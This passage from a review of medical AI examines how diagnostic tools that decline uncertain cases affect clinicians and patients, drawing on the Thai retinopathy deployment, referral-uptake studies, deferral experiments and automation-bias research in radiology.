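| Tasks | The dermatologist must choose between discharge and a clinic visit, using images that the software could not analyse |
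| Tools and technologies | The phone, the skin lens, the review screen, and any message about why there is no classification |
| Physical environment | The light and space in the room where staff take the photograph, and interruptions where the dermatologist reads it |
| Organisation | The number of free clinic appointments, and who has the authority to ask for another photograph |
| External environment | The 28-day standard for urgent referrals, and national guidance on which cases a person must review |

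The elements also affect one another. An excellent dermatologist cannot make up for a clinic with no appointments for five weeks. If the message arrives while the patient is still in the room, the photographer can retake the picture in a minute instead of the case going to a specialist. The software's measured accuracy would be the same in all these situations.

SEIPS helps investigators decide where to look, but it does not predict which element will fail or how much harm will follow. The model is hard to prove wrong because an investigator can nearly always find an element to blame after a bad outcome. The formula for team error is narrower, but data can contradict its prediction. Asan and Choudhury's review also found few direct comparisons in human factors research on AI. Of the 48 studies from 2010 to 2020, about 26 used surveys or interviews, and only five compared an AI model with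 clinicians. The best-known evidence for the sociotechnical view comes from observing a tool in use.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The country had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes, but their ability to assess the photographs varied. Many could tell that an eye was abnormal but not how severe the disease was.

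Before the AI arrived, the nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. Results typically came back one to two weeks later. If an image looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and usually got advice within days, occasionally within hours. The process could take up to ten weeks, but a patient with an unclear photograph did not necessarily have to travel, because the nurse could send the photograph instead.

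Google Health developed software that could, in principle, replace this wait with a result in less than ten minutes. In laboratory tests it had identified signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses used it in 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. They visited the clinics regularly over eight months to observe eye screening and interview the staff. A separate study measured the software's accuracy at the same time.

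The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a quality threshold, to avoid giving unreliable answers. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work.

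The nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed that a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye and that the patient would travel unnecessarily. They sometimes spent time retaking or editing the photograph, hoping the software would accept it. The software ran on remote computers, so slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. in a clinic that screened only ten people in its first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they worried about the time, cost and travel an immediate referral could involve.

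In this account, the software worked as its designers intended when it declined to read poor images. But the service had no good arrangement for handling those cases afterwards, and automatic referral had removed a step that used to work, in which a specialist looked at the photograph remotely. An evaluation that counted only wrong answers would have recorded these cases as errors avoided.

Beede and colleagues did find benefits. Nurses could identify a positive case immediately and refer the patient sooner, and Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool. Observation and interviews are better for finding out how delays happen than for measuring how many patients they harm. The study shows that rejected images led to burdensome and probably unnecessary referrals, but not that anyone lost sight because of them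 or that patients as a whole did worse than under the old system.

During the study, the researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral. Beede (2020) says in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. Patients had a different outcome with the same software and threshold, which is the study's clearest support for the sociotechnical view.

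*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and the software was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Retinal specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so this figure comes from a service with more human support than most clinics could provide. Of all patients, 31.5% needed a referral, for reasons including retinal disease, ungradable images and poor vision.

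### Ungradable images and missed appointments since then

Ungradable images have remained common. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, the researchers sampled one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Google's software judged 947 of them (20.9%) ungradable, while human graders judged only 596 (13.1%) ungradable. At least 351 of the software's rejections (37%) were therefore photographs that the graders could read. Better lighting might reduce the total, but some of these patients faced a referral only because the software's threshold was stricter than a human grader's.

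Researchers have also begun to measure how many patients attend their specialist appointments. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) combined six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI-assisted screening as under the usual arrangements (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the Thai study, because it suggests that AI screening can help people reach a specialist. But the six studies varied widely in their results and in how they handled ungradable images.

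| Setting | Time allowed | Ungradable images | Attended after AI screening | Attended in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, young people with diabetes | 6 months | None | 64% | 22% |
| US, primary care | 12 months | 29.4%, counted as referrals | 55.4% | 18.7% |
| US, programme previously graded remotely | 90 days | 35.0%, counted as referrals | 35.5% | 12.0% |
| Rwanda | 12 months | Excluded | 51.5% | 39.6% |
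| China | 2 weeks | Excluded | 77.8% | 58.4% |
| Thailand | Not specified | Share unclear, counted as referrals | 89.1% | 77.3% |

Much of the improvement came from changes to the work around the software. In the first two US studies, the comparison patients had been told to see an eye doctor just because they had diabetes, while the AI pathway referred only those with a reason to go. The primary care clinic also phoned patients to arrange the appointment, and the Thai service sent text reminders. Leigh and colleagues therefore credit the redesign of the whole pathway and rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

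The Rwandan trial is the most informative of the six about the work system, because in both groups AI determined who needed a referral. The researchers randomly assigned patients to hear the result immediately or to wait three to five days for a human grader. Attendance was 11.9 percentage points higher with the immediate result, though the statistical evidence was borderline (p = 0.048). Timing alone may therefore change how many patients get care. However, the trial excluded patients whose photographs the software rejected, and these patients would have no immediate result to act on.

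Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues screened 645 patients with AI and referred 201 in the Thai study in the table, *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025). A specialist who read the images remotely agreed with 129 of the referrals, and 115 of those patients (89.1%) attended. That percentage leaves out the other 72 people, more than a third of all referrals. The comparison figure is based on only 22 patients, of whom 17 attended.

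Attendance was far lower in Punjab, India. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) covers 390 people aged 60 or over who were screened at a community health centre and in their homes. Staff advised 159 of them to visit the district hospital, either because the software had found significant disease or because the image was ungradable. A month later, only 23 (14.5%) had gone. In interviews, patients and health workers described difficulty travelling, cost, and a lack of knowledge about the disease. The study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when facilities closed and people avoided hospitals, so 14.5% is probably not typical. Low attendance still limited safety for this group, because even a perfect eye specialist at the district hospital could have made a correct decision within the month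 for at most about one in seven of the people referred.

Neither Chauhan and colleagues' 14.5% nor Leigh and colleagues' pooled result separates patients with an ungradable photograph from patients with a positive result. The two groups may well behave differently, because patients have a stronger reason to take a day off work if they are told the computer found damage in their eye than if they are told the photograph did not come out.

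### Clinicians as the final guarantors

Many rules for medical AI address its errors by requiring a clinician to review its output. In the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors without giving patients a reliable safeguard. Their example is an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have needless and possibly harmful treatment. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision and may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

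The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such review. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that it makes clinicians the "final guarantors" of systems whose workings they cannot see, when caring for patients already takes them to the limits of their time and attention. The policy relies on them to do both jobs and reliably catch a complex system's errors. In a Lancet viewpoint, *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh (2026) likewise considers human oversight more symbolic than protective, because time pressure and automation bias can reduce it to cursory approval.

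A supporter of deferral could fairly answer that this criticism applies to AI that gives too many answers. Had the software declined to assess the nodule, the endocrinologist would have had nothing to override, which is a real advantage of deferral. But Toro-Tobon and colleagues' point about responsibility still applies. When the software declines, the clinician becomes answerable for a case the developer's product could not handle, whether or not the hospital has provided the means to decide it.

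Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary which says that, for their judgement to protect patients, clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. The Thai nurses lacked authority. They often had an opinion about a rejected photograph, but the original protocol required the patient to see a specialist anyway. When Beede and colleagues asked what they hoped for from the AI, several nurses had said that doctors dismissed their assessments and that the software might help to prove those assessments right.

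*Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* gives a more general rule, that accountability should go with control. Bienefeld and colleagues surveyed 19 data scientists and interviewed 61 intensive care clinicians about how to divide six tasks between people and AI. They advise that if a system is less reliable than people and its users cannot understand, predict and control it, either accountability should move away from those users or the AI should have a much smaller role. If the system is at least as reliable as people, they would consider letting it work alone. Both groups preferred full automation for monitoring patients' vital signs. The sociotechnical view is therefore compatible with extensive automation, but it is harder to reconcile with a human check that exists in name only.

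These are mostly arguments about how oversight should work, and they don't measure how often it fails. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 papers, supports the general point that making a clinician responsible does not by itself prevent predictable failures. The remedies it lists are mainly proposals. Explanations of the AI's reasoning are the most common (24 papers), and rules for roles and escalation are much rarer (6).

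### Would a forced guess be better?

Supporters of deferral have a strong reply to the Thai study, which is that the obvious alternative to declining a dark or blurred photograph was to guess. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, another study from India, the software had a lenient quality check and accepted 682 of 686 eyes, whereas human graders found 50 ungradable. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, and the software accepted all 21. A stricter tool would have sent these patients to an eye doctor, whom many people with cataracts need to see anyway. The software also detected only about a quarter of the eyes with diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, although the published figures do not show how many it missed because of poor images.

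Suppose 200 people have unreadable photographs and 20 of them have disease that needs treatment. Suppose also that the software, if it had to guess, would correctly flag 60% of the people with disease and wrongly flag 20% of those without it.

| | Refer all 200 | Force a guess |
|---|---|---|
| People referred | 200 | 48 |
| People with disease among them | 20 | 12 |
| People with disease who are told they are clear | 0 | 8 |
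| People with disease who see a specialist, if half of those referred attend | 10 | 6 |

Referring everyone finds more disease at any attendance rate, as long as the rate is the same under both policies, so poor attendance alone is not a reason to guess. But if half the patients attend after a positive result and only a quarter after an unreadable photograph, six people with disease would see a specialist under guessing and five under referral. Guessing would still falsely reassure eight people, who might then skip their next check, and referral would still require four times as many appointments. The attendance rate after an unreadable photograph could determine which policy is better for a particular clinic, but the pooled studies do not provide it.

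Supporters also say that the fault in Thailand lay in lighting and staffing, which a health service can fix. There is good evidence that conditions matter. A 2024 report by MDedge describes a study at Temple University in Philadelphia in which photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two ophthalmology clinics. The ophthalmology clinics had a trained eye photographer, which the study's leader considered a key difference. The Rwandan trial used eye drops to widen the pupil when it was small and the image was ungradable, and the later Thai study began dilating pupils partway through.

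Anyone who makes this reply already accepts much of the sociotechnical view, because they agree that the lighting and the photographer determine whether a deferral is safe. The remaining disagreement is about who is responsible for them. MIT Technology Review reported in 2020 that US and European rules for approving such tools focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require better patient outcomes. Under such rules, a manufacturer could regard a badly lit room as the clinic's failure. Beede told the magazine that developers need to understand how a tool works for people in context before they deploy it widely. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor whose own company makes retinal AI, also thought that a tool should fit into a process where people discuss sources of uncertainty instead of simply rejecting them.

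Remote review by a specialist, the fix that worked in Thailand, also needs staff. If the country met its 60% target and the software declined a fifth of patients, each of the 200 retinal specialists would have about 2,700 ungradable cases to review a year, or roughly 11 every working day. Each would have 13,500 a year if they had to read the photographs of everyone screened. Deferral could therefore save them much of this reading, but only if the health service sets aside time for them to review the declined cases.

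## Whether clinicians judge a declined case as they would have judged it alone

Forecasts of how well clinicians will judge declined cases usually come from decisions that people made without any AI. In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023), physicians and an AI model each checked chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was uncertain about 20.8% of the X-rays. On those, the physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the model 59.6%, so a hospital that passed such X-rays to physicians might expect to gain about ten percentage points of accuracy on them.

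But a physician who receives a film from the tool also knows that the model declined it. The gain could exceed ten points if that knowledge makes physicians more careful, or disappear if it misleads them. On the sociotechnical view, clinicians will react to the fact that the tool declined a case, as they react to the rest of their working conditions.

### Clinicians with one score missing

Jabbour and colleagues tested this with the respiratory failure model described in the first section. They turned the records of 45 real patients into short online cases, each with a history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to decide which of the three diagnoses applied. Each of the 259 clinicians worked through nine cases, rating how likely each diagnosis was and choosing treatments. They had no AI for the first three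 cases. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's scores and 134 to see a version that could withhold some.

The model made 135 predictions, covering three diagnoses for each of 45 patients. The researchers used the known answers to pick out 28 on which it was mostly wrong, with an average accuracy of 10%, and replaced those scores with the deferral message. No hospital could have a deferral rule this good, because it would require knowing the answers in advance. In an experiment, however, such a rule makes it hard to attribute any remaining harm to the tool declining the wrong cases.

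Before starting the AI cases, clinicians in the deferral group had to answer correctly a question about what a deferral meant. The correct answer was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and was leaving the assessment to them.

The table shows how clinicians did on the 28 predictions that the model mostly got wrong.

| | Clinician alone | All AI scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
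|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed diagnoses, where the disease was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, where it was absent | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, where the patient needed one | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments, where the patient did not | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Diagnostic accuracy fell by ten points when clinicians saw the wrong scores, but most of that loss disappeared when the researchers withheld the scores. In the study's appendix, the three diagnostic accuracies are two or three points lower, but the gaps between them are nearly the same. Treatment accuracy recovered only partly, but the difference between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant. Someone who looked only at accuracy could conclude that these clinicians judged declined cases much as they would have judged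 them alone.

Their mistakes had changed, though. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 31 when they worked alone and 42 when the model deferred. This rise of 11 percentage points, or 35% in relative terms, was statistically significant. The abstract gives only the relative figure, which readers could mistake for 35 more missed treatments in every 100. Missed diagnoses rose by 7 percentage points, or 18% in relative terms, which was not statistically significant.

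False diagnoses fell by the same 7 points. On these estimates, clinicians were as good as before at telling patients with a disease from patients without it, but were more reluctant to say that a disease was present. The treatment results are worse, because clinicians missed more treatments and gave no fewer needless ones. For someone in hospital with respiratory failure, a missed antibiotic is probably more dangerous than an unnecessary one. The formula for team error in the first section counts the two mistakes equally, so it would understate the harm.

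Clinicians missed about as many treatments when the model deferred (42%) as when it showed them its wrong scores (41%). Withholding the scores therefore prevented the additional needless treatments but none of the additional missed ones. One possible explanation is that the three cases without AI always came first, and clinicians may have been tired or hurrying by the later cases. This would have increased missed treatments in both AI groups, so random assignment to one group or the other does not rule it out. The results on the other 107 predictions, which the researchers never withheld, count somewhat against this explanation. Missed treatments there fell from 15% without AI to 11% in the deferral group, although the mostly correct scores would have helped.

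The best argument for the tool is that clinicians in the deferral group made the right treatment decision on 83% of those 107 predictions, compared with 76% without AI. Over all 135 predictions, a rough weighted average gives 73% correct for clinicians alone, 75% with every score shown and 77% with the wrong scores withheld. A hospital could reasonably prefer the tool with deferral to no tool, as long as the real deferral rule came close to the ideal one in the experiment and the hospital could monitor for missed treatments.

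### Physicians, other practitioners and perceived difficulty

The researchers also compared 191 physicians with 66 physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose medical training is shorter. The table gives their treatment results on the 28 difficult predictions.

| | Correct alone | Correct with all AI scores | Correct with deferral | Missed treatments, alone | Missed treatments, with deferral |
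|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 62% | 52% | 54% | 32% | 43% |
| Physician assistants and nurse practitioners | 66% | 48% | 61% | 31% | 41% |

The wrong scores harmed the performance of physician assistants and nurse practitioners more than that of physicians, and withholding the scores undid most of the harm. Physicians lost only ten points, but regained just two of them when the scores were withheld. Missed treatments rose by a similar amount in both groups, so longer training did not seem to protect against the effect of the deferral notice. The study was too small to test these differences for significance. Previous use of AI also seemed to matter, but clinicians who had used it before tended to be older and were more often physicians.

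Clinicians rated the difficulty of each case on a four-point scale. The average was 1.17 when they worked alone, 1.20 with all the scores and 1.27 with deferral. The increase of 0.10 from working alone to deferral is small, and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance. If the increase is real, it suggests that clinicians did notice the warning. They may have responded to a case that felt harder by holding back from a diagnosis instead of looking again.

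### Why a missing score might lower suspicion

Jabbour and colleagues think some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the model had not found the disease, even though these clinicians had passed the check. This is plausible, since people can give the right definition on an instruction page and still read a blank as a "no" several cases later. Jabbour and colleagues also think clinicians may have needed more training with the tool to understand that they still had to consider a condition without a score.

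Their other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because it comes to mind easily. Suppose a patient is breathless, and the model gives heart failure a high score, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease a low one, and defers on pneumonia. Heart failure now comes to mind easily and would explain the breathlessness, so the clinician may not go on to consider pneumonia, even though the patient could have both.

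An experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives this idea some support. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one version of an AI tool listed treatment plans for clinicians to consider. They chose one of those plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided clinicians. Even when the listed plans were poor, the rate at which clinicians chose them rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. Another version listed options to avoid. When it wrongly warned against a good plan, clinicians chose that plan 4.1% of the time, down from 15.5%, so they were responding to the advice as well as to the mention of a plan. Listing a plan as worth considering is also a mild endorsement, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of availability, and none of its tools deferred cases to clinicians.

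A clinician can also be right to be less suspicious after a deferral. Of 1,000 patients, 300 of them with pneumonia, a tool might confidently identify 270 of the 300 and confidently clear 530 of the other 700. The 200 patients it declines would include only 30 with pneumonia, or 15%, half the rate among all the patients. Clinicians who had worked with this tool for a year would have good reason to treat a deferral as mild evidence against pneumonia. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had no such experience, and the researchers had chosen the deferrals by looking at the model's errors. A hospital could reduce guesswork by telling staff how common each disease is among the cases its own tool declines.

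The setting was also artificial. The clinicians, most of whom worked in US university hospitals, took a roughly 20-minute online survey for a $50 gift card, and no patient depended on their answers. On a real ward, they might be more careful or have less time to think. If physicians in practice lost about seven points of accuracy, as these clinicians did on treatment, most of the ten-point advantage in the chest X-ray comparison would disappear, but most of it would remain if they lost only the two points seen in diagnosis.

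### Volunteers and photographs of animals

An older experiment found that telling people about a deferral made them more accurate. Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online for the animal-spotting task described in the first section, which used photographs from the Serengeti. Participants first trained on ten practice images with the model's answers.

Each participant then judged 80 images. The selective prediction system had declined all of them, but participants were not told this. The researchers randomly assigned 20 images to each of four kinds of message. The same image could therefore appear with a notice for one person and without it for another, which makes this a cleaner test of the notice than a comparison with earlier, unaided cases.

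| What the participant saw with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| A notice that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 57% |
| Both the notice and the prediction | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues published exact figures for the top two rows, and the other rows are calculated from the averages they reported. The notice alone raised accuracy by a statistically significant 3.5 percentage points. The researchers suspect that participants took the notice to mean the image was difficult and concentrated harder. They suggest that later studies collect timing data, which could help check this.

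Showing the prediction reduced accuracy, because people were most easily misled on the images they found hardest. By design, the model was right on exactly half of the images. Without seeing a prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images the model classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance. When the prediction appeared without a notice, accuracy rose by 5.1 points if the prediction was correct and fell by 8.7 points if it was wrong. Participants were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure of their own answer.

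These results support withholding a doubtful prediction and announcing that the model has deferred. They also show how badly old records can predict performance on declined cases. In the records behind the deferral rule, individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of images, but participants who saw the deferral notice were right on only 61.9% of declined images. Part of that drop is artificial, because the participants were not the original volunteers and the researchers had balanced the images. In a test set of about 150,000 images, the model was right on 57.7% of those it declined. By a rough calculation, if the declined images in the experiment had contained the same proportion of model errors, participants would have been right on about 60% of them, barely better than the model.

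Bondi and colleagues did not expect the results to hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. They asked two experts who worked with the Serengeti images to take the same survey. Both did better with the deferral notice, but two people are too few to support a conclusion.

### Why the notice helped volunteers and may have misled clinicians

The notices in the two studies meant different things. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) distinguishes systems that assign authority over a case, as in learning to defer, from systems that control only what information a person sees. Bondi and colleagues' notice was of the first kind, where the system hands over the whole decision. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians were already responsible for the whole patient and learned from the notice only that one of three scores was missing.

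A clinician who sees two scores and a gap can still rely on those two scores, whereas a person who receives a whole image with no prediction has nothing else on the screen to use. Jabbour and colleagues consider this a likely reason why Bondi and colleagues' findings did not transfer. Their experiment cannot confirm it, because every withheld score came with a notice and no group saw the notice with all three scores missing. It would help to repeat the experiment with one group that sees a notice and no scores, and another that sees the remaining scores with no notice in place of the missing one. If missed treatments rose only among clinicians who could see other scores, a designer could fix much of the problem by withholding all the scores when any of them is unreliable, but clinicians would then lose the good scores, which did help them.

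The two studies' results may also conflict less than they seem to. Bondi and colleagues' main comparisons use overall accuracy, which could stay the same or improve even if people missed more animals, as long as they also raised fewer false alarms. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, diagnostic accuracy fell by only two points, alongside a larger shift towards missed disease. Bondi and colleagues' volunteers also began at 58.4% accuracy on a task most had probably never done before, so they had plenty of room to improve when told to look harder. Clinicians reading about a patient with respiratory failure may already have been looking as hard as they could.

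The mix of cases that a tool declines may also affect judgement, but neither experiment covers this. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) had 226 participants make 33,900 judgements in a simulated deferral system that sent them too many items of one class, and compared this with a more balanced mix. The study was looking for the test-taker's effect, in which students who notice that the correct answer to a multiple-choice exam keeps appearing in the same position doubt themselves and change answers that were right. It concluded that an unbalanced mix can alter people's accuracy and may make the human-AI team worse overall.

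A radiologist might react similarly after 30 declined X-rays in a row that all look normal. Changing the confidence threshold would then affect the radiologist's accuracy as well as the number of X-rays to read, even if each X-ray were no harder than before. Half of the images in Bondi and colleagues' experiment contained animals, so it could not have detected this effect.

### Breast screening panels that overrule the AI

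Few experiments have tested how people respond when an AI abstains. Researchers know more about what happens when an AI gives an answer and a person disagrees. Although disagreement differs from abstention, studies of it can still show whether experts read an image differently when they know an AI has already analyzed it.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren and colleagues had 22 NHS readers work in pairs to settle the 8,732 arbitration cases. When the AI had been the second reader, the pair saw its marks on the mammogram and the first human reader's opinion on paper, so they knew which opinion came from the AI. The AI recommended recalling 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the pairs correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them (73.8%). They also overruled its recall of 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. The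 original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 appeared before the next screening round, and 52 were found at that round.

The 80 cancers that appeared later are of most interest because a recall might have led to an earlier diagnosis. Two human readers also flag some of these cancers early, and panels dismiss many of those cases too. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

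| Cancers found after the original screening | AI as second reader | Two human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged by at least one reader before arbitration | 124 | 51 |
| Women still recalled after arbitration | 31 | 21 |
| Share that survived arbitration | 25% | 41% |

With the AI, readers flagged more than twice as many of these women, and the panels then dismissed a larger share of them. This does not necessarily show prejudice against the AI, because it had often marked the wrong place. For 84 of the 93 overruled recalls, the researchers could compare the AI's marks with the known location of the cancer. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36, only the cancer in 24, the cancer along with other places in 20, and only one of several cancers in four. A panel that dismissed a mark on healthy tissue had judged that tissue correctly, even though the woman had cancer somewhere else.

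Panels could also look at earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. About three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all the women in AI arbitrations. A panel that saw no change over three years therefore had a sensible reason to overrule the AI, though that decision sometimes turned out to be wrong. The AI also gave no explanation for its marks. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options. Distrust may have contributed, but much of the result could be explained without it.

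### Second readers who know the first reader was an AI

A smaller study in Strasbourg varied whether readers knew the source of the first opinion. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, asked four radiologists to act as second readers for 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. For each woman, the first opinion came at random from either a commercial AI tool or one of five other radiologists. The second reader learned the source in a random half of the cases. All the marks appeared as the same kind of box, to make the source hard to guess.

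Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the first opinion and 13.6% when they did not, a statistically significant difference. According to the study's abstract, the increase came from knowing that the first reader was an AI. However, the comparison in the results appears to combine cases with a known AI and cases with a known radiologist, so second readers may check more closely whenever they know who gave the first opinion.

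The comparison between AI and human first readers is easier to interpret. After the researchers adjusted for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. Most of the difference came from second readers rejecting the AI's false alarms. They rejected 63% of its marks on harmless large calcifications but only 21% of those on harmless masses. Before the study, they had all read a page on the tool's performance and common failures.

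Despite this extra checking, final accuracy was lower after an AI opinion (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI marked so many healthy breasts that second readers could not correct them all. Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a radiologist had marked. Most of the dismissed cancers were small or subtle, so the AI's marks may have been unconvincing. Distrust of machines seems a less likely cause, because seven of the dismissals occurred when readers knew the opinion came from an AI and six when the source was hidden.

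There were 95 cancers among the 220 women, so the readers were probably more alert than they would be in ordinary screening, where Sossavi and colleagues assume that about 6 breasts in 1,000 have cancer. The correction rates are therefore a poor guide to practice, but the comparisons between randomised conditions are more trustworthy.

In the Strasbourg study, the same experts corrected more errors when they knew where an opinion had come from, even though the images and marks were of the same kind. This weakens any forecast for declined cases that treats a clinician's accuracy as fixed. The size and direction of the effect do not carry over, because a declined case has no AI opinion to correct. An AI's mark, even a wrong one, gives the reader a place to look and an opinion to dispute. When the AI declines without marking anything, the reader has to search the whole image and has only the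 notice to interpret. An experiment in breast screening could test this by giving radiologists the same declined mammograms with and without the notice, and counting missed cancers separately from needless recalls.

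## How experience and training change the result

People may call a radiologist experienced because she qualified 25 years ago, reads forty chest X-rays a day, or has used the hospital's AI tool since it arrived. A hospital choosing who should receive the cases its tool declines will probably think of senior staff first, but a senior consultant may rarely read chest X-rays. A registrar who reads them daily may be new to the tool.

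Hardly anyone has tested whether years in practice, skill at the task or familiarity with the tool predicts who does well on cases the AI declines to decide. In the abstention experiments in the previous section, Jabbour and colleagues found a similar rise in missed treatments among physicians and practitioners with shorter training, and Bondi and colleagues had only two experts. The other experiments on experience showed clinicians the AI's answer and measured how they responded to it.

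### Years in practice and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence that experience protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. An AI system appeared to suggest a rating for each one. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

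| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones. Even the very experienced group then gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) notes that the AI was simulated and warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the results do not show how well each group would have done without one.

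*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a smaller study, does include that comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI, but only 23.3% of the time with the false alarm on screen. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

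Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, but the figures without AI are nearly the same for all three groups. On these scans, experience helped readers resist a wrong AI answer but made no visible difference when they had no AI answer. Clinicians usually have no AI answer for a declined case, so seniority may matter less there than the mammography results suggest.

### Skill at the task

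A year later, a much larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), found that experience predicted very little about how AI affected a radiologist's accuracy. It analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 possible findings on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the truth. With AI, some radiologists' average error fell by as much as 1.4 points and others' rose by as much as 1.3.

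The researchers used three facts about each radiologist to try to predict who would benefit more from working with the AI: whether they had more than six years' experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools before. Those predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points on average, and the others by 0.09, so the predictions were no use for choosing who should work with the AI.

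These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues because the AI in the larger study was seldom badly wrong. Its estimate was within 20 points of the truth for 176,130 of the radiologists' judgements, and the radiologists improved slightly in these cases. It was more than 80 points off for only 371 judgements, where the radiologists became 16.8 points less accurate. An average across all these judgements mostly reflects the effect of good advice, so experience had little chance to protect radiologists from bad advice.

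Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from the AI either. Yu and colleagues showed that a study can easily reach the opposite conclusion if it uses the same cases to measure both skill and improvement. A radiologist who has an unlucky run of cases without AI will probably do better next time, with or without help, which makes the AI seem to help weaker radiologists most. When Yu and colleagues used separate cases for the two measurements, the relationship between skill and improvement was no longer statistically significant.

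Skill did predict accuracy with the AI, since radiologists who were better without it were generally still better with it. A review of studies on bone fractures, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026), offers some support. Junior doctors working with AI performed worse than senior ones, although the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the type of scan.

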